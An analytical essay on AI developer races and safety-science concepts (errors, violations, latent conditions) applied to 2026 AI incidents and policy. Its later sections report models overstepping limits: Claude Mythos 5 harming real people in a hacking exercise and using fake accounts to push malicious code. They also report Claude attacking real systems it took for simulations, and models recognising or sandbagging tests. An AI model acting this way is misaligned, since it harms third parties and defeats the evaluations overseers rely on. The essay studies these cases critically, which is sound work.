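In the example, each developer can only cut corners or not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI and each chooses how careful to be. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and *μ*, then picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by at most 1, so when *μ* is large, capability matters more than cutting corners.

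Unlike a single neutral project, the teams also care who wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The two effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full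 safety. More teams and more enmity therefore both make the race more dangerous.

The table applies their formulas, with enmity at 0.5, to show the chance of a disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, *μ* = 2 | 5 teams, *μ* = 2 | 2 teams, *μ* = 4 | 5 teams, *μ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 19% | 44% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 12% | 27% |

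Extra competitors usually raise the risk, but not always. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, five teams are slightly safer than two. Only weak teams take big risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is only just ahead will drop precautions to stay there, while one that knows it has a large lead can be careful. In the bottom row, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, so close races are more dangerous. But when enmity is low and skill gives little advantage, knowing rivals' strength too can be safer than knowing only one's own.

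The model leaves out a great deal. It has a single finish line, whereas AI companies release one system after another, and any of them might cause harm. It also assumes that precautions only slow a team down. One comment in *ai arms race*, a page of comments on the model on the forum LessWrong, suggests that teams may have to be safe in some respects for their AI to work in the real world. Another proposes adding a government regulator to the model.

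Both changes can be tried on the 20% case in the table, though these comments are not a finished model. If better-working systems made up for a fifth of the speed lost to precautions, all five teams would choose full safety and the risk would drop to zero. A fine would have the same effect if it rose with the precautions a team skipped and reached 5% of the value of success for a team that skipped them all. If success were worth $1 trillion, the maximum fine would be $50 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's law. Most of the riskier cases would need more.

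### What the companies did in November 2026

If the race model is roughly right, we should expect developers to carry on even when their own staff see the danger. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on November 24, gives some evidence of this. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described models so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Some researchers and employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

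The report makes it hard to argue that nobody at these companies has noticed the danger. Its sources were anonymous, though, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Executives could also sincerely disagree with their staff, as the managers did before the *Challenger* launch.

Some of the people Mills spoke to were discussing whether to keep the strongest models for internal use. Doing so would not end the race, because companies could still use those models to build better ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

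On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

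The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate also covers only how soon the capabilities arrive, and six weeks of security work could help more than a few days' postponement.

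Outsiders also can't check how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to the next stage of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause.

Amodei announced a second restriction, on using AI to improve AI. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 14-day wait kept up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. It estimates that the longer wait would delay it by about two months, on the generous assumption that the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

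One would expect that difference from a company in a race, which accepts a small burden alone but asks the government to impose a larger one on every developer.

### Proposals for a shared limit

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power, but they also want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary, quotes their two principles, that the limits should evolve over time and that developers should have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each threshold. Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits.

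*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Companies could agree on a perplexity figure, but a model can also become more capable through reinforcement learning without predicting ordinary text any better. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

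Britain wants governments to agree on one. It will hold the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
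- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four directly limits how fast companies may proceed, though the first would do so indirectly if governments took it literally. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Britain is putting this agreement ahead of a dedicated domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

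In the United States, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, according to Transformer, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

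### Is "the race" an excuse?

Companies in a race can blame their rivals for risks they themselves chose to take. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic helps create the pressure it complains about. It tries to stay ahead so that others will copy its safety practices, but staying ahead also makes them hurry. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, concedes that a leading company speeds up the field and that it could still set an example from second place, though a weaker one. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

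In the example of the five developers, the gain of 3 was fixed, but real companies can change it. A company loses more by delaying if it has promised investors rapid growth, and less if it has built a reputation for caution. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If holding back brought a developer recruits and customers worth more than 2, it would no longer gain by cutting.

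Companies have also slowed down without waiting for their rivals, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic did with its six-week delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading the day it announced the delay, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Investors were evidently not alarmed, though they may have thought the delay trivial.

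The companies may be less hostile to each other than the race model assumes. In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the idea, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, adds that the White House pushed back. But companies give up very little by supporting a slowdown in public until one of them has to slow down before the others.

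A comment on StanislavKrym's post gives the best defense of continuing. Suppose a company believes things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping unilaterally would then make the world more dangerous. This reasoning is sound if the numbers are right, but all five developers can believe this about themselves, even though at most one of them can be the safest.

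So the race is partly an excuse. It does not justify skipping a three-day test or failing to tell the public about an incident, because taking these steps would put a company at little disadvantage. It explains much better why no company stops for a year.

### Why detection and punishment fall short

Better testing would not help the five developers in the example, because they already know the odds. It would help if they had underestimated the danger. If a cut added four percentage points of risk instead of one, the developer making it would lose 4 to gain 3, and even a selfish developer would stop. But any cut that adds between 0.6 and 3 points harms the five as a group and still benefits the developer that makes it, so a selfish developer would make it even knowing the exact risk.

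None of the five developers has broken a rule, so there is nothing to punish. A court could still make a developer pay for the damage after a disaster. The expected cost of one cut to everybody is 105, so full liability would easily outweigh a gain of 3. But no company can pay for a catastrophe. If the most a court could take from the developer was another 100, its expected cost would rise only from 1 to 2, which is less than the gain of 3, so it would still cut. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability should stay in force but isn't enough on its own.

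### What a common rule would have to do

A common rule has to make cutting unprofitable for every developer at once. In the example, an expected penalty of more than 2 would do that. Each developer also has to be able to trust that the others are complying, or it will suspect it is falling behind. Amodei proposes evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Karpf objects to his comparison of these evaluators to bank regulators, who have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

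The rule should cover models that companies use internally, since those are the ones that speed up research. It also needs a boundary that people can see, as Rasmussen recommended. A waiting period makes the boundary easy to see, because anyone with access to the company's records can count the days, though people would still argue about which models are new enough to need one. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

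If companies published their perplexity scores before agreeing on a limit, the race might speed up, because each would learn how narrow its lead was. Rasmussen wants people to know where the danger begins, and the scores would reveal something about that. But they would also reveal something about how close rivals are, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing this usually makes the race more dangerous.

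The five developers could write such a rule themselves, but it would protect only their own interests. Suppose that launching sooner increased the whole market, so that each developer gained 6 even when all of them cut. They would all agree to cut, since each would come out 1 ahead, while everyone else faced an expected loss of 500. So someone who represents the public has to help set the limit.

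Governments tend to be slow to develop detailed safety requirements. Rasmussen cites an estimate that American regulators typically need 6 to 10 years. The United States avoided some of this delay with a general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards and lets them decide how. A similar duty for AI developers could take effect sooner than a detailed rule, but developers would argue about what counts as a recognized hazard, just as OpenAI argued about its own framework.

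An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips, and the two governments have taken steps toward a hotline for reporting incidents. The AI Futures Project estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. That is shorter than the 6-to-12-month lead that Amodei says American companies sometimes have. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and no American lead is long enough for that without an agreement with China.

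## What the cases share, and where the frame fits AI poorly

Developers in a race can each add to a shared danger without making an error or breaking a rule, so safety science has no ready label for what they do. Several of the other cases are hard to label too. The table compares all nine.

| Case | Was there a rule? | Was it adequate? | Was the departure known? | Was harm expected? | Who wrote the rule? | Kind of failure | Remedy it suggests |
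|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers and offshore workers | Yes | Speed limits, mostly; offshore procedures, not always | Yes | No | The state, or the employer | Violation, often situational offshore | Cameras on roads, workable procedures offshore |
| *Challenger* | Yes, on reporting problems | Partly | Probably, for the failure to report | No | NASA | Shared mistake, and probably a violation | A separate route for objections |
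| Ford Pinto | Only a professional norm | No | Yes | Some fires | Nobody yet | Known risk, accepted to save money | Larger penalties, compulsory risk estimates |
| OpenAI's shortened testing | Yes, without a minimum time | No | Disputed | No | OpenAI | Hurried work under a loose rule | Fixed testing time, power to postpone |
| GPT-4o update | A release process that ignored sycophancy | No | No departure | No, only vague doubts | OpenAI | Mistake | A new test, and a delay for unexplained doubts |
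| Hugging Face break-in | No clear rule on when to stop a test | No | No sign of one | No | OpenAI | Mistakes and latent conditions | Monitoring, incident reports |
| Anthropic's policy change | Yes, until Anthropic changed it | Disputed | No departure | Some risk | Anthropic | None of the usual kinds | Outside approval, or a delay |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes | Ambiguous | Disputed | No | OpenAI | Possible violation | An outside interpreter |
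| Race between developers | No shared one | No | No departure | Yes, by many | Nobody | Collective failure | A common rule with penalties |

### Broken rules and expected harm

In the Pinto case, Anthropic's policy change and the race, people expected a real chance of harm but broke no rule that was in force. Where people did break a rule, or may have, they seem to have thought that no harm would follow. None of the nine cases clearly shows the amoral calculator of the textbooks, who breaks a rule while expecting a real chance of harm. But we can't tell from nine well-documented cases how rare such people are, and a manager who had weighed deaths against profits would have had good reason not to write it down.

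In six of the nine cases, the organization that made the decision had also written the rule. Of the people in the table, only drivers and offshore workers had to follow rules that somebody else had written.

Some cases are hard to classify. *Challenger* needs two labels, because managers at Marshall shared a mistaken belief about the seals and probably also broke a reporting rule. Nobody can classify the release of GPT-5.3-Codex until someone with authority decides what OpenAI's rule meant. Anthropic's policy change is a failure only if the new policy is worse than the old one, and people still dispute whether it is.

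Latent conditions are the easiest part of the theory to apply to AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another example. Anthropic first deployed models with filters to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but the filters did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026, and nobody noticed the gap for eleven months.

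### Are the labels only hindsight?

Some safety researchers reject the vocabulary. Hollnagel, who described the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, considers human error a meaningless concept, according to *In Defence of the Human Factor*, an article on cybersecurity. He and Amalberti argue that investigators look for "acceptable" causes, which lie in one part of the system, cost little to correct and fit what people currently regard as an explanation. A careless employee fits these criteria well, because the company can fire him without changing anything else.

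Sidney Dekker makes a similar argument about violations. People constantly adapt procedures to get their work done, and usually nobody minds. After an accident, someone compares what they did with the rulebook and calls it a violation. Dekker therefore thinks that who gets to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where the line is.

Anthropic's explanation of its break-ins in 2026 changed substantially. In a letter to Congress, the company said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this account, according to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A misconfiguration is an easy cause to accept because an engineer can correct it without retraining anything. By August 31, Anthropic still blamed poor operational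 security, but it also blamed two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic also had to judge whether Claude had really mistaken the systems for simulated ones, so the question of error or violation now arises for software as well as staff.

Defenders of the distinction can reply that Anthropic changed its label because it had looked at more evidence, as the IAEA group did for Chernobyl, so labels can be right or wrong about what happened. They can also reply that Reason doesn't use "error" to assign blame. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* summarizes his contrast between a person approach, which blames individuals for forgetfulness or carelessness, and a system approach, which treats errors as consequences of the conditions people work in. In the system approach,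 an investigator who finds an error still has to ask what produced it.

The driving research provides another reply. Reported violations were associated with faster driving, but reported errors were not. Hindsight cannot have created that difference, because there had been no accident to explain.

These replies show that the distinction holds for individuals, but Dekker's question about who draws the line is still a good one for AI, because the company under suspicion usually draws it.

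### Slices of cheese and loops of control

The Swiss cheese model has its own critics. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* groups it with the domino model of the 1930s, in which each event triggers the next, and warns that investigators' choice of model influences what they find. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* calls the Swiss cheese model "complex linear" because it explains an accident as a combination of several failures.

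The picture can make the slices look independent when they aren't. If three checks each miss one fault in ten, independently of one another, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three. If all three rely on the same evidence, the share that gets through may be close to one in ten. Two of OpenAI's checks on the GPT-4o update shared evidence in this way, since both relied on users' approval.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control instead. In her account, each level of a system, from legislators through managers to machines, has to keep the level below it within safe limits. A controller needs an accurate picture of what it controls and feedback to keep that picture up to date. Accidents happen when a controller fails to give a necessary command, gives it at the wrong time, stops it too soon, or gives a harmful one.

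Leveson's approach fits the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in very well. An investigator using it would spend little time on whether the on-call staff made an error and more on why the company had no working feedback. The approach also suits the race among developers, where no controller above them can limit them all.

Supporters of the Swiss cheese model can answer that it was never meant to be a full theory. The safety expert Ronald Westrum, quoted in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, told an American advisory committee in 2000 that it had become "the common language" for complex accidents. He recalled a conference where six speakers in a row showed the diagram. The model gets people to look beyond the last person who touched the equipment, which is useful even if the slices are not separate. Reason did not think the holes were independent, because he expected latent conditions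 to make active failures more likely.

Leveson's approach still needs the distinction between errors and violations. A control loop can fail because the controller misunderstands the system, or because it understands the system but pursues a different goal, and better feedback corrects only the misunderstanding.

### Rules that their authors can change

Even if these critics are wrong, AI development itself creates problems. One is that developers write, interpret and revise their own safety frameworks.

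Anthropic weakened its pause commitment in this way before dropping it. Collman, Rogero and Brewer noted in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that by March 2025 the company had removed a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei later defended the policy's revisions and the separate framework for California as necessary for flexibility. Developers do need some flexibility, because even good rules need revising when the technology changes every few months. But investigators can identify a violation only if a rule stays unchanged long enough for someone to break it.

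Outsiders can limit this freedom, but at present they often depend on the company's cooperation. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report but had not used it. A separate regulator may not limit this freedom either. Barkett and colleagues note that managers at the Federal Aviation Administration overruled their own engineers, who had raised concerns about certifying the Boeing 737 MAX.

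### Knowledge at the bottom, decisions at the top

When a driver speeds, the same person knows the limit and decides to exceed it. In an AI company, a tester may see the warning, a manager may summarize it, and an executive who has read only the summary may approve the release. In that case, there is no single answer to whether the departure was known. Before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, one team knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not.

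The Swiss cheese model also tends to place errors and violations at the front line and latent failures in management. An AI release can reverse this. A tester's slip may be the latent weakness, and an executive's approval two weeks later may be the last act before a dangerous model reaches the public.

Neither problem is unique to AI, since Thiokol's engineers and Ford's crash testers did not make the final decisions either. But the best evidence that errors and violations differ is about individuals, and it's uncertain how far it applies to decisions that involve many people.

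### Too few releases to count

Researchers can tell that speed cameras work by counting crashes at many sites over several years. They cannot do this for catastrophic releases of AI, and a short record without disaster proves little. NASA flew 24 successful shuttle missions before it lost *Challenger*. If every launch had carried a 12% risk of disaster, there would still have been about a 5% chance of 24 successes in a row. AI developers learn even less from a good record, because each major release is a different model, whereas NASA kept flying the same type of spacecraft.

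Researchers can measure how often one model misbehaves in one test. On August 4, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a hacking exercise in which it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and disabled the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

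With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Even a precise figure would apply only to that model, in that exercise, without safeguards. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests, so even its own later results may not be comparable.

### Models that recognize tests

An O-ring erodes the same way whether or not an engineer is testing it, but an AI model may behave differently if it detects signs that a task is artificial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

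In one of the institute's runs, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and the institute published separate investigations in October. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether the newer models behaved better because they were better trained or because they recognized the test.

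This disagreement matters a great deal when deciding whether to release a model. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 5% of real tasks but never in a task it recognizes as a test. If it recognizes no tests, running 200 will almost certainly reveal the problem. If it recognizes 90% of tests, only 20 of the 200 on average can reveal the problem, and there is about a 37% chance that none will. Making the tests harder to recognize helps much more than running more of the same kind.

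Developers can't assume that a model behaves better whenever it thinks a task is a test. In Anthropic's own incidents, Claude's reasoning leaned toward the view that real systems were simulated, and it attacked them. A model that looks well behaved in an honesty test because it thinks it is being tested may, for the same reason, act recklessly in a hacking test.

Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to tell a mistake from an accepted risk. A company that has never heard of it and trusts a good test result has made a mistake. But in March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the tests of the model's alignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its own limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".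 If a later release goes wrong for this reason, Anthropic could say that it was misled, but not that it didn't know this could happen.

### METR's review of October 2026

In that August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February.

METR's reviewers examined the new rating in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

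The reviewers were also not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk, so an all-clear from such a review is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that a review reports a low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. If the review reports a low risk, the chance that the risk is high falls only from 10% to about 8%. If the review missed a high risk just 10% of the time, the same report would reduce the chance to about 1%.

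Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not investigate the company's systems themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments, so the criticism seems to have survived intact.

Limited ability becomes less reassuring over time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, relied partly on it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that the length of software tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The paper also found that it was increasingly hard to measure what models can do.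 If a model can deliberately do badly on a test, the evidence that it is too weak to be dangerous has the same flaw as the evidence that it is well behaved.

### Decisions that no rule covers

It is hard to establish that a decision was a mistake when people disagree about the odds. Suppose a company's executives think a release has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, some of their staff think 10%, and the safety framework sets no limit. The executives launch without breaking any rule, and nothing bad happens. Both groups thought that was the likely result, so it hardly shows who was right. Even a catastrophe would not prove that 1% had been an unreasonable estimate.

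Collman and colleagues, writing in a series by authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think companies avoid this problem by not stating the odds. They reviewed five developers' frameworks and found that none provided for estimating probabilities, including the probability that a test would miss a dangerous ability. They say NASA, by contrast, frequently publishes its estimate of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. Petroleum companies often record known risks with either a plan to reduce them or a manager's explicit acceptance.

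One objection is that any number for AI would be a guess. Collman and colleagues reply that the point of publishing a guess is to let other people criticize it. NASA's history suggests that this would help but not settle what the number should be. After *Challenger*, Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Shuttles flew 135 times and two were lost, so the engineers were much closer. It took three decades of flights to establish this, and AI developers won't have a comparable record for any one model.

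Experts can disagree even after seeing the same confidential documents. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the company's own researchers were uncertain too. Better detection would narrow such disagreements but might not end them before a launch date. These cases lack a rule about who may accept a disputed risk on other people's behalf, and how large that risk may be.

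### Aviation and nuclear power also began without settled rules

Perhaps the theory fits AI badly only because AI is new. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but the US federal government did not begin to regulate civil aviation until 1926. According to Barkett and colleagues, mature industries built their safety norms over decades, often in response to accidents. Even the nuclear industry, which had strict rules from early on, had to change its approach to safety after Three Mile Island. If AI develops in the same way, outsiders will gradually take over the writing and interpretation of rules, and errors will become easier to tell from violations.

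This is partly convincing. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their testing after the break-ins of 2026, much as an airline would after a near miss. Barkett and colleagues also concede that people in AI safety are more aware of the dangers than NASA, Boeing or the nuclear regulators were at a comparable stage.

But aviation had advantages that AI may lack. An early crash killed a few people, and investigators could usually examine the wreckage before the next design flew. Barkett and colleagues fear that a large AI failure might be impossible to recover from, or too obscure for anyone to learn the right lesson. Aircraft also change slowly. Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737 when it certified the 737 MAX, and it still made serious mistakes. AI developers may replace a model before they have finished studying it.

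Barkett and colleagues suggest borrowing two institutions that aviation took a long time to build. One is an accident investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of both the industry and its regulator and publishes its findings in full. The other is a system that lets staff report problems anonymously and without punishment. Such an investigator could have found out what OpenAI's staff knew in June 2026 without relying on OpenAI's account.
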